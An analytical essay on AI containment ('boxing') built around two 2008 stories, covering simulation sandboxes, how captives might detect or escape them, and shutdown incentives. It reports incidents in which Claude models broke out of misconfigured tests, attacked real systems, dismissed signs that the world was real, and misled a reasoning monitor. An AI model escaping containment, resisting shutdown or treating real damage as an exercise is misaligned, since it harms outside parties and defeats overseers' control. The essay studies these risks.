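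Old texts can be hard to learn from because computers have to read them from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned from such text only 30 per cent as efficiently as from human transcriptions, or 70 per cent as efficiently after simple cleaning. Small models trained on less text can have other weaknesses. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that GPT-1914, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, was free of later ideas but less fluent and cogent than real writing from the period.

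Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through misdated documents or modern editors' footnotes. Despite a filter meant to remove such material, talkie can still give details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing for leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably included later information. Even a small leak could invalidate the 1911 test, because a single paragraph about curved spacetime would reveal the main idea.

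A failure would therefore prove little for now, as the model might be too small or its texts too poor. A success without leaks would be strong evidence that AI can make a discovery like Einstein's from texts like those he had, but it wouldn't support the claim about the webcam.

### Proofs and guesses about nature

Some researchers expect language models to fail the test however large they get. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds patterns in many observations, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and quickly mastering deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the leap that abduction requires.

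The main evidence is general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, so a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system looking for the shortest description of the data might well have added the planet too, since curved spacetime complicates a theory before simplifying it. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached general relativity by imagining physical situations, such as a person falling, and suggests that AI would need realistic simulations of the world to do the same.

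This argument is a serious problem for the falling apple example, because the webcam footage gives even less reason to look beyond Newton than Mercury's orbit did. But it doesn't establish that language models can't make the leap. Prediction errors drive a model's training, but a trained model can also reason about conflicts between theories. Zahavy grants that one might notice the clash between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, which is close to where Einstein began. It is also unclear why a model would need more than the many descriptions of falling it has read to imagine a fall.

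AI's recent results in mathematics count against the idea that it can only recombine what it has read, though they don't show that it could discover new physics from a few observations. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, and several other models reached gold in 2025. Aristotle, another system, has produced verified solutions to open research questions. Zahavy cites all of these results but counts them as deduction, since a proof only draws out what the axioms already imply. But finding a long proof usually means inventing definitions and intermediate claims that nobody had thought of, and seeing whether they lead anywhere.

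One reason is that a system asked to prove a theorem is usually given the statement. It can also safely make many attempts, because an automated proof checker rejects false steps. Someone inferring physics from a few observations has to come up with the statement as well, and may find thousands that fit. If they all predict the same data, only a new observation can rule any of them out, and it may be years away.

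A captive could therefore do mathematics in a box with no incoming data, but it would need outside data to learn which of many consistent theories is true of its captors' world.

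## Containment: what the captors would have to get wrong

A captive can learn about its captors' world and affect it only through channels they leave open. In both 2008 stories, the captors open the important channels themselves, mostly for sensible reasons. Stricter captors could have kept all of these closed, but their captive would have been less useful.

### What the captors grant

| Grant | Who makes it | What the captor wants | What the captor has without it |
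|---|---|---|---|
| A way to reply | Yudkowsky's aliens | A conversation | A captive to watch but not to question |
| Access to a network | Yudkowsky's aliens | Yudkowsky gives no reason | A captive that knows only what they send it |
| The truth about the outside | Cliff | An ally who can explain the others | Phites who are experts on a made-up physics |
| A laboratory | Cliff | New hardware | Designs that people have to test themselves |
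| Full speed during experiments | Cliff | Results within days | The same results later |

The reply channel is the easiest to defend, because there is no point in questioning a captive that can't answer. Network access is harder to defend. In *That Alien Message*, humanity talks the aliens into granting it. If the aliens wanted humanity to learn their physics, they could have sent copies of the papers without opening a connection that humanity could use to send something back. But real developers routinely connect their models to the internet, since a model that can look things up and use websites gets more done, so the aliens' decision looks less foolish now than it did in 2008.

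Humanity can complete the last steps of its escape without the captors' permission, because the laboratory staff and the alien who mixes the vials don't know that a captive exists. Once a captive can communicate with the public, containment depends on the least careful person it can reach.

Cliff has a better reason for his laboratory. The physics inside Sapphire is a simplified, game-like model, so the Phites can't design hardware for our world without experimenting on it. A careful captor could have had people run the experiments, refusing any they didn't understand and freezing the Phites in between. The Phites wouldn't have noticed the wait, but Cliff is too impatient. He won't even let them use a telescope, because pointing it would take an eternity at their speed, and thinks of giving them astronomy books instead. He takes the risk to gain a lead over his rivals, though the story never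 shows that he needed it.

### Carelessness and incomprehension

Yudkowsky's aliens fail through carelessness. They never check whether their pupil is holding something back or watch what it does on their network, though they are able to do both.

Cliff is careful for much of the story. Even after the six-month freeze, Crace runs Sapphire more slowly than usual so that the Thought Police can make up for the information they lost when the Phites changed their language. But Cliff can't understand what he is watching. On the last day, he can't understand the Phites' machines either. They build an atomic-scale computer in the laboratory and load it with complex software, and Crace can say only that the software doesn't look like an upload. When Cliff suggests modelling it, Crace answers that the Phites would be doing something else by the time his physicists had made sense of it.

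Carelessness and incomprehension need different remedies. More staff, better procedures and a suspicious temperament would do much to prevent carelessness. A captor's surest protection against incomprehension is to forbid anything that nobody outside can understand. That rule would have stopped the Phites at their first improvement to their own brains, but it would also have made the project pointless, because Cliff wanted them for ideas he couldn't have himself.

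Captors can also become careless when they no longer understand their captives. By the final evening Cliff can't follow the physics, but his experts approve of it. He intends to have the Phites pause and explain themselves soon, certainly before he lets them emigrate. Until then, he has in practice stopped checking.

### What a safer captive is worth

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. They discuss resetting the Oracle after each question so that it can't build up a relationship with the person asking. The professor in Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" has much the same power over his workers. But captives who lose their memory of earlier work can't continue it.

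The remaining danger is in the answers, since people ask questions in order to act on what they hear. Shortening the answers helps less than one might expect. Twenty bits are enough to pick one chemical out of a million. That chemical could be worth a fortune if it cured a disease, but somebody would have to make it and give it to patients without knowing why the captive chose it.

Mathematics offers a much better trade-off between safety and usefulness. A captive could write a thousand-page proof, a simple program could check it, and the captors could then destroy the proof unread and keep only the result that the theorem is true. If the checker is sound, they have learned something valuable from one bit of output. But few customers want only that. Much of the demand is for AI that will work for hours on real computer systems, where the work consists of effects on the outside world and can't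 be reduced to a yes or no. Chalmers expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring such constraints, and Cliff, who is always watching his rivals, behaves as Chalmers expected.

### A world with no visible outside

A simulation box is meant to keep the captive ignorant instead of silent. According to *The leakproof singularity*, Chalmers said in 2009 that he expected simulated evolution to be the way to reach human-level AI and go beyond it. He thought doing this inside a virtual world was both the most plausible route and the safest. Cliff had taken that route in fiction the year before.

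Chalmers was less hopeful when he set out the argument in full in 2010. Captors must observe the captive, and its behaviour can then influence them. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could behave in ways that made its observers want to release it, even without talking to them. The captors therefore have to keep information about themselves from leaking in, but they designed the captive's world, and its design reveals something about them. Chalmers added that a sufficiently advanced mind might try to get out merely because somebody might have built its world. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

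He still recommended virtual worlds for the first systems, which would be at about the human level or somewhat above it, because he thought captors could expect to observe them safely, at least at first. One of his designs runs the captives' minds separately from the physics of their world. When they examined their own bodies, they would find no brain and would probably decide that minds aren't physical. They would also have no obvious way to alter their minds. The Phites, at the opposite extreme, left Cliff's monitors behind by altering their own brains.

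Jacob Cannell went further in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would rationally believe they were human. They wouldn't want to escape because they wouldn't think there was anywhere to escape to. Their operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to anyone's thoughts. Cannell considered a world with no trace of a maker, and one with an openly present god who performed miracles and told people to keep working. He suggested making computers weaker and AI harder to build in the captives' world, to delay the point at which they created AIs themselves and began to question their own situation.

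He argued that the plot of "That Alien Message" depends on a "large and obvious grand reveal". If information enters the simulated world only once, when people build it, and afterwards only flows out, its inhabitants have nothing to decode. He is right about the story, because humanity learns from the flickering stars that something is out there. Without them, Yudkowsky's physicists would have gone on studying their own universe.

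Keeping the captives ignorant of their captors could make them less useful. Cannell hoped the captives would develop useful technology that people outside could simply read about. A commenter objected that a cure for cancer found in a simulated world might not work in ours unless the two worlds matched very closely, so people would have to test and adapt everything and would lose most of the benefit of the captives' speed. Cannell could make the match closer by copying our world in detail, but then the captives would grow up among human books and habits, which would give them the information about their captors that Chalmers wanted to keep from them.

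### Could the captives tell?

Other commenters on Cannell's 2010 post doubted that the deception would last. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant and manipulative adult in an equivalent way. The same critic argued that a world with no sign of a designer would have to grow from a very simple starting point, because anything more complicated would reveal the designer. The critic thought that running it from there to a civilisation would take too much computation, and that any short cuts would leave traces. Cannell replied that physics is the simple starting point, and that the simulation could begin only a few generations back. He also asked how the critic knew that our own world wasn't a simulation.

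The critic was confident only of not living in a simulation "written by agents who are dumber than me". When somebody asked whether that included dumb agents with very fast computers, the critic limited the claim to makers for whom computing takes a noticeable share of their resources. This is a large concession, because the captors in "That Alien Message" are dim aliens with enormously powerful computers.

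Cannell also argued that even a perfect reasoner living inside the video game Pac-Man could never find out about us. He said he was as sure of this as he was that two and two make four. The rules of the game explain everything the reasoner sees. Any theory that adds an outer universe, where apes evolve and invent video games, predicts the same observations but takes longer to state, so Solomonoff induction gives it less weight.

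Cannell is too confident here. The argument depends on the prior, and it isn't obvious that this favours the game alone so heavily. Somebody has to specify arbitrary details such as the maze and the ghosts, and a thoughtful inhabitant might wonder why the universe contains exactly four ghosts. More seriously, Cannell treats escape as something that requires knowledge. A captive that gave its makers a one per cent chance of existing could still address them just in case, as people have long done in prayer.

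Nobody in the argument could settle it, but the captors have the harder task. Cannell's captors must hide every flaw for as long as the world runs, and it runs so fast that human repairs are slow by comparison, while the captives need to notice only one flaw. Being able to rewind the world helps the captors a little, if they realise that somebody has noticed.

### A world of swords and magic

In Cannell's 2022 proposal, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, the captives are there to show whether a particular AI design produces agents that are both capable and altruistic, not to invent things for us. Developers would then use the best design outside. For most agents, the only information that leaves the box is a score of a few bits at most.

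The captives would live in a world without computers or even the words for them. Magic would stand in for technology, as a hard puzzle that rewards whoever solves it. It could include counterparts of nuclear weapons, so that the testers could see what an agent does with great power. Cannell isn't worried that a genius would see through this. He writes that if Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BC, he would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. Cannell puts the risk of escape close to zero. The simplest version of such a world would be a text adventure run by a language model.

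He worries more about religion. Agents who expect a judgement after death have a selfish reason to be kind, so the testers learn little from their kindness. He would therefore give them either no such belief or a belief that they will be judged on something unrelated to altruism. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which seems to him largely unconcerned with an afterlife, and from the wide range of beliefs that Greek philosophers explored. He admits that real societies have repeatedly drifted towards belief in a divine judge, and remarks that if our world is such a test, it seems poorly designed.

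People without computers came up with the idea of a maker many times, which also counts against Cannell's claim that the captives wouldn't suspect anything. In Egan's story, a few Phites speculate in roughly the right direction before they have computers, and Primo guesses much more exactly soon after they invent them. Cannell could fairly answer that a vague suspicion wouldn't give the captives a plan for escape. People have studied theology for thousands of years without finding a way out of the universe, and the captives would have little to work with as long as nobody outside replied.

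This design is the most convincing reply here to the claim that captors must lose control of any channel they keep open. The captors learn something while granting almost nothing. But they have postponed the risk, because an agent that behaved well among wizards may behave differently when developers rebuild it with more computing power and teach it about our world. People could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the agent's behavior in the box even if the box held perfectly.

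Cannell also advises against putting a somewhat superhuman AI in such a box if it has already absorbed much of the internet, because it might be hard to contain and its knowledge of simulations could spoil the test. Today's leading language models have been trained on much of the internet, including discussions of AI boxing and, very probably, both 2008 stories. The vintage models that Levine and colleagues train on old texts are closer to what Cannell wanted, but they are far less capable.

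### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well language models can tell a test from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models which were which. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

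The models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show how often they think about it unprompted. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to keep a captive from knowing that it is in a box. A model that suspects a test may behave well because of that suspicion, which is the same difficulty Cannell saw in religion.

Models that are good at recognising tests can still be wrong, and in 2026 several made the opposite mistake. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Neither story explores this route. Yudkowsky's humanity decides not to look for bugs in its simulation, but captors who grant their captives nothing can still misjudge how secure the containment is.

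The news led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, and a later search found a fourth. In each case, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the test machines to the real internet, and nobody noticed for months.

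Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was genuine and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

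Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the scene. The date was correct, but a model's training data end some time before anyone uses it, so the real date can seem fake to it.

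### Mistake or excuse?

In July, Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when that could do harm.

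Some of the evidence for bias comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier part of the run. The fresh copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those copies would also not have seen the instructions that announced a simulation. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need stronger evidence to conclude that the system is real. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and sees something ten times as probable in the real world, the odds are still about 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

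In a second, more telling experiment, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, and reran the model from there. The model more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If believing it was in a simulation had made the attack seem acceptable, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. Even at odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a simulation, a one-in-eleven chance of attacking real people is a good reason to stop.

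The captives in both stories correctly discover that their world is a simulation, which is the discovery that designers of simulation boxes try to prevent. These models, by contrast, encountered the real world and explained away the signs that it was real. They didn't need to want to escape, since Anthropic found no goal beyond each model's assigned task. One commenter on LessWrong had suggested building an AI that always thinks it is in a simulation and still in training, so that it would never dare to turn on anyone. The Mythos 5 case suggests that such an AI might still be dangerous, because it could treat real damage as part of the exercise.

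Anthropic later rebuilt a version of the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. That makes the 30 per cent hard to interpret, and testers can't safely run the test in the real world to find out how a model would act there.

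The open connection was the kind of carelessness Yudkowsky's aliens show, and closing it would have prevented all four incidents. But closing it isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

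The monitoring failure is closer to Cliff's problem. When Anthropic tried its newer safeguards on the records, the ones that block harmful actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated and the actions as harmless. The monitor could read that reasoning, whereas Cliff's software failed because it couldn't translate what the Phites were saying.

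## Motive, sympathy and the use of fiction as argument

The people in Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" want to escape, but he gives them almost no reason to, so readers have to supply one. By contrast, the Claude models that broke into real companies were, as far as Anthropic could tell, only trying to finish their tasks.

### What human captives bring with them

Humans have an innate fear of death because they descend from animals that stayed alive long enough to breed. Most people would resist being switched off even if they had no plans for the next day. AI training, by contrast, usually rewards a program for good answers, and a program that answers well scores just as highly if it then stops running.

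Viewers also bring their own curiosity to these stories. One viewer of the 2024 animation wrote that, as a superintelligence, they would probably want to scan and emulate every brain in existence to learn about their own origins. The comment is better evidence of the viewer's curiosity than of a machine's motives. An AI might study its captors just as thoroughly because the knowledge was useful, or ignore them because it wasn't.

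The plot depends even more on loyalty, because generations of the crew work on a plan they won't see carried out. Copies of an AI might find this easier, since copies with the same goal can work together without affection. But each copy might instead care only about its own conversation, and then the plan would never start.

Human characters are probably a better stand-in for language models than for the AIs Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of machines that refuse to be switched off and people who fear death. A model could therefore behave like a frightened captive even if nobody designed it to, and that behavior would be a problem for its captors whether or not the model felt anything.

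Developers also train these models to be helpful. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, why it shouldn't give us hope that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. A commenter on *That Alien Message* had used the same analogy, arguing that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people happily frustrate that purpose and see nothing wrong with it. So a process that selects for something can produce minds that want something else. The analogy doesn't show how often this happens when, unlike in evolution, the selectors can inspect the results and try again.

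### Why almost any goal might be enough

The standard reply is that an AI can have reason to stay switched on without having human feelings. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro developed this argument, called instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* explains the argument clearly, although its title takes the other side. An AI whose only goal is to forecast the weather will forecast more if it keeps running, gains resources, improves itself and stops people from changing its goal.

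Crawford (2023) explains why this matters for control. If the argument is right, the goals we give an AI also give it a reason to resist being switched off. People often reassure themselves that an AI will pursue only those goals, and that we can switch it off and fix it if it misbehaves, but the first assumption would then undermine the second.

The AI doesn't have to dislike anyone either. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the case he denied. One step was that a machine devoted to making paperclips doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found some other wording too full of jargon to judge. Soares similarly argues that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, we tend to die as a side effect.

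The main objection is that all this describes what would be useful to a planner with its own goals, and an AI may not be one. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), raises this objection. According to the reviewer, the book first argues that an AI has no wants of its own but that we can reason as though it does, and later chapters treat it as acting in its own interest. The reviewer has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but doubts whether AI should be thought of as having preferences at all.

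A chess program illustrates what each side gets right. It helps an opponent to assume that the program wants to keep its queen, whether or not it really wants anything. But the program never tries to stop the opponent from unplugging it, although that would end its game, because it plans only moves on the board. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to an AI only if its planning takes into account that it can be shut down.

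Even then, the size of the goal matters. Suppose an AI cares only about completing one task. If it cooperates with its captors, it completes the task with probability q, and if it tries to escape, with probability r. It gains by trying only when

r > q

A weak robot sent for coffee might have q = 0.98 and r = 0.3, so it should fetch the coffee. If the task is to turn the whole planet into paperclips, the captors will never allow it and q is practically zero, so r = 0.01 is enough to make escape worth trying. A very capable AI might have r = 0.99 even for the coffee. If it cares about nothing else, it will take over the building to gain one percentage point. Crawford notes that some people do argue that even a coffee errand could end in a takeover.

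Most people wouldn't do that, because they care about things besides coffee. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that plans well beyond its present task and has nothing to restrain it, and nobody knows how common such AIs will be. The speed and insight described in the story also raise r, so the traits that make a captive better at escaping also give it more reason to try.

### Whose side to take

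Readers who root for humanity in the story may feel some obligation to a confined AI. Within a day or so of publication, a commenter asked how moral it would have been to build half a billion years' worth of thinking beings to want exactly what some tentacled aliens would wish for. Yudkowsky answered, "Immoral, of course", and added that a Friendly AI should not be a person. He accepted the reader's sympathy as justified and proposed building an AI that would not warrant it.

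Another commenter, Julian, objected that rewiring a human is wrong because it overrides what that human already wanted, whereas an AI that started out friendly would have no earlier wishes to override. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI wouldn't be a tortured being in chains, but gave other reasons to start with an AI that isn't a person. An AI's makers might misjudge what gives such a mind a life worth living, and only a person can be wronged in that way. If the AI were a person, they would also be creating somebody as a means of saving the world. A very powerful new person with a right to shape the future would leave less of it for existing people to shape, and nobody could undo the decision. Julian replied that most parents have children partly for their own enjoyment, but he came to agree with starting with a non-person.

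*[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, which summarises a later essay by Yudkowsky, extends the worry to people inside the AI. If a confined AI predicts someone's behaviour with a detailed enough model, it might create a conscious mind, which would then be trapped inside the AI.

Yudkowsky's solution requires a way to tell persons from non-persons, and nobody has one. One commenter argued that consciousness comes in degrees and compared the ethics of boxing an AI to questions about animal rights. If that is right, developers may confine something that matters morally to some extent, without knowing how much.

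But sympathy for a captive doesn't settle whether to release it. Doctors who quarantine an infectious traveller owe that person food, company and release as soon as it is safe, but they still keep the traveller confined until then. A reader can consistently hold that a confined AI's interests count and that letting it out would be wrong.

Conitzer, in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, uses a different reversal to ask what obedience would be like from the inside. He imagines humans aligned with ants, who do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts rather than looking after them well by human standards. Those concepts may be too limited to give useful guidance. Most readers would hate to spend their lives this way. Their reaction helps them imagine how odd human instructions might look to a superintelligence, but it is a bad guide to whether the superintelligence would mind, because a creature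 that had always valued what ants want might be content.

### What happened to the aliens

Yudkowsky's narrator looks back on aliens who never suspected anything. The past tense is ominous, and the animation's line "and then it was over" is even more ominous, but readers and viewers never learn whether any aliens survive.

Early readers filled the gap in very different ways. One expected humans to be careful, avoid being unplugged, and then be happy to cooperate with their simulators. Another thought most humans would worship the simulators. A third argued that humanity would have to control the computer it ran on, since it couldn't trust the aliens to protect the machine from, say, an asteroid. This reader expected war as a result. A fourth, who had had nightmares about the ending, took the story as an example of a mind that finds it safer to subjugate or eliminate its hosts than to leave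 them able to switch it off.

An escape is a disaster for the captors only if the captive goes on to harm them, deliberately or as a side effect. Yudkowsky doesn't argue for this premise in the story. Readers who assume that humanity was merciful have no reason to take the ending as a warning, while those who picture a planet of dead tentacled creatures may stop cheering. Leaving the aliens' fate unstated is good storytelling, because it lets readers enjoy the victory before they work out that they are in the aliens' position, but it also leaves them to supply the step from escape to catastrophe.

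### The warning about fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned against using fiction this way seven months before he published the story. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. They define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction.

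Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they treated them like history, as if a very smart AI had already caused a nuclear war on another planet. He caught himself doing the same when somebody cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who has advanced brain implants but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

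He argues that even a careful novelist can't make a forecast, because a story has to follow a single path. In his example, a novelist who wanted to show real uncertainty would have to write that the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a shimmering black disc with 45, and nobody would read that for pleasure.

Picking out one detailed future also takes a lot of evidence. Yudkowsky treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, meaning its starting probability is about one in 2^100. It would take about 98 bits of evidence to raise that to one in four, where the idea would be worth discussing. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules is raising the idea without nearly all of that evidence.

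### Does "That Alien Message" break the rule?

A reader who concludes from Yudkowsky's story that captors are easy to fool has learned this from aliens he made dim. The story also shows only the case in which all five premises set out earlier are true and the captive wants to leave. If each of these six conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 53 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 12 per cent. These figures treat the conditions as independent and so may be too low, since a captive fast enough to satisfy one is more likely to satisfy others.

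He also complains in his essay that *The Matrix* makes people forget how many kinds of mind an AI might have. Stories with human captives have the same effect, though less noticeably than stories with a robot army.

In other ways the story does better than the films. The essay quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun. Yudkowsky tells something close to that story and keeps it fun by putting the reader on the winning side. The essay's most serious objection to borrowed fiction is that it stops people from using their own imagination. The first half of "That Alien Message" gets readers to work on the bits themselves, though the second half gives them much less to do.

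Whether the fallacy occurs depends on how someone uses the story. It is worthless as evidence ("look how easily the aliens were fooled"), because Yudkowsky could equally have written careful aliens.

A story used as an illustration accompanies an argument that does not depend on it. A catalogue entry for the animated *That Alien Message* describes it as a thought experiment that illustrates the strategic advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. Anyone can check the points about redundant data and speed ratios without the story, but the persuasion of the aliens depends on it, because Yudkowsky never says what humanity told them.

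Yudkowsky seems to have meant the story mainly to help people who can't imagine how a captive could learn anything. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". A proof can explain a rule of probability, but he has to write a character who uses the rule to let readers feel what using it is like. The decoding scenes give one example of a captive learning, in enough detail to follow, and that is a fair answer to somebody who says no such example is conceivable. The scenes don't make such learning any more probable, though readers who can now imagine it may easily start to think it likely.

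### Later use and the quarrel over the analogy

People have linked to the story in discussions of AI for more than a decade. Examples include a 2014 reading-group post on ways to control a superintelligence, a 2025 essay on the assumptions behind AI control, and a December 2025 introduction to alignment. The transcripts of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and of the question session that followed also link to it.

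Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) covers the same problem in its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", which includes a discussion of how an AI could threaten us while stuck inside a computer. The main page of the chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, doesn't mention "That Alien Message", but the book has its own, longer story about an AI called Sable. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The charge of unfalsifiability would also fit "That Alien Message" (2008) as a whole, because a captive that hides its abilities until it has won looks just like a harmless one. It fits the story's separate claims about data, speed and channels less well, since people can test those.

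The sharpest exchange came in September 2024, in comments on the animated *That Alien Message*. titotal, who had criticised the falling-apple example the year before, called it a really fun story but a really bad analogy for AI risk, because the humans in the story have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, whereas an AI has only what its developers provide. titotal argued that humanity will tend to have more computing power than an AI until the AI has taken over part of the world, and thinks that first partial takeover is a large part of the difficulty.

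This is a strong objection to the picture of a captive with thousands of years to run experiments. It is weaker against a captive that mainly needs to think and write quickly, because the captors' total computing power helps only if they use it on the captive.

titotal also ridiculed the scene in which humanity works out how the aliens reproduce. The animation's own figures support him. A million years of frames amount to 167 minutes of video, so the hundred or so frames that arrive in the first thousand years amount to about ten seconds. Nobody could learn from ten seconds of a creature handling a rock that its species reproduces asexually.

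His last objection was that the aliens have never met a captive before, while real developers will have dealt with many weaker AIs first and will probably get some warning. In his version, the first message from the stars is a threat instead of a lesson on the word for "rock". The aliens say that the last people they contacted got into their internet and caused deaths, and that they will delete the whole universe at the first sign of trouble. The break-ins of 2026 partly support his objection, since developers did get warnings from models that were far from unstoppable. But Anthropic noticed its own cases only months later, and aliens that took as long to notice would have lost.

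A commenter called mako yass defended the story by distinguishing two ways of using analogies. Some people pick whichever story most resembles their situation and act as if it were happening again. Good reasoners use a model that they have tested against many stories and that still works in situations unlike any of them. On this view, the mismatches deserve discussion but don't make the story bad, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have wanted careful readers to reason straight from it. Another commenter replied that this would be reasonable for a fanciful tale about one way things might go, but that the story appears to reflect what Yudkowsky strongly believes will happen, without any warning shots. mako yass thought this missed the point. The reply does miss the point about analogies, but it explains why critics hold this story to a higher standard than *The Terminator*, whose makers weren't asking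 anyone to change policy.

Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, agreed with titotal that the story is a poor analogy for AI risk. He still considered it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AIs would threaten humanity's existence if they were misaligned and nobody had taken other serious countermeasures. These conditions exclude most of the claims that the story can't support. He assumes the AIs are misaligned, which gives them the motive that human captives would already have. He also limits the claim to "very superhuman" AIs, which excludes any system near the speed and ability of present models. The condition about countermeasures matches the story, since Yudkowsky's aliens take none.
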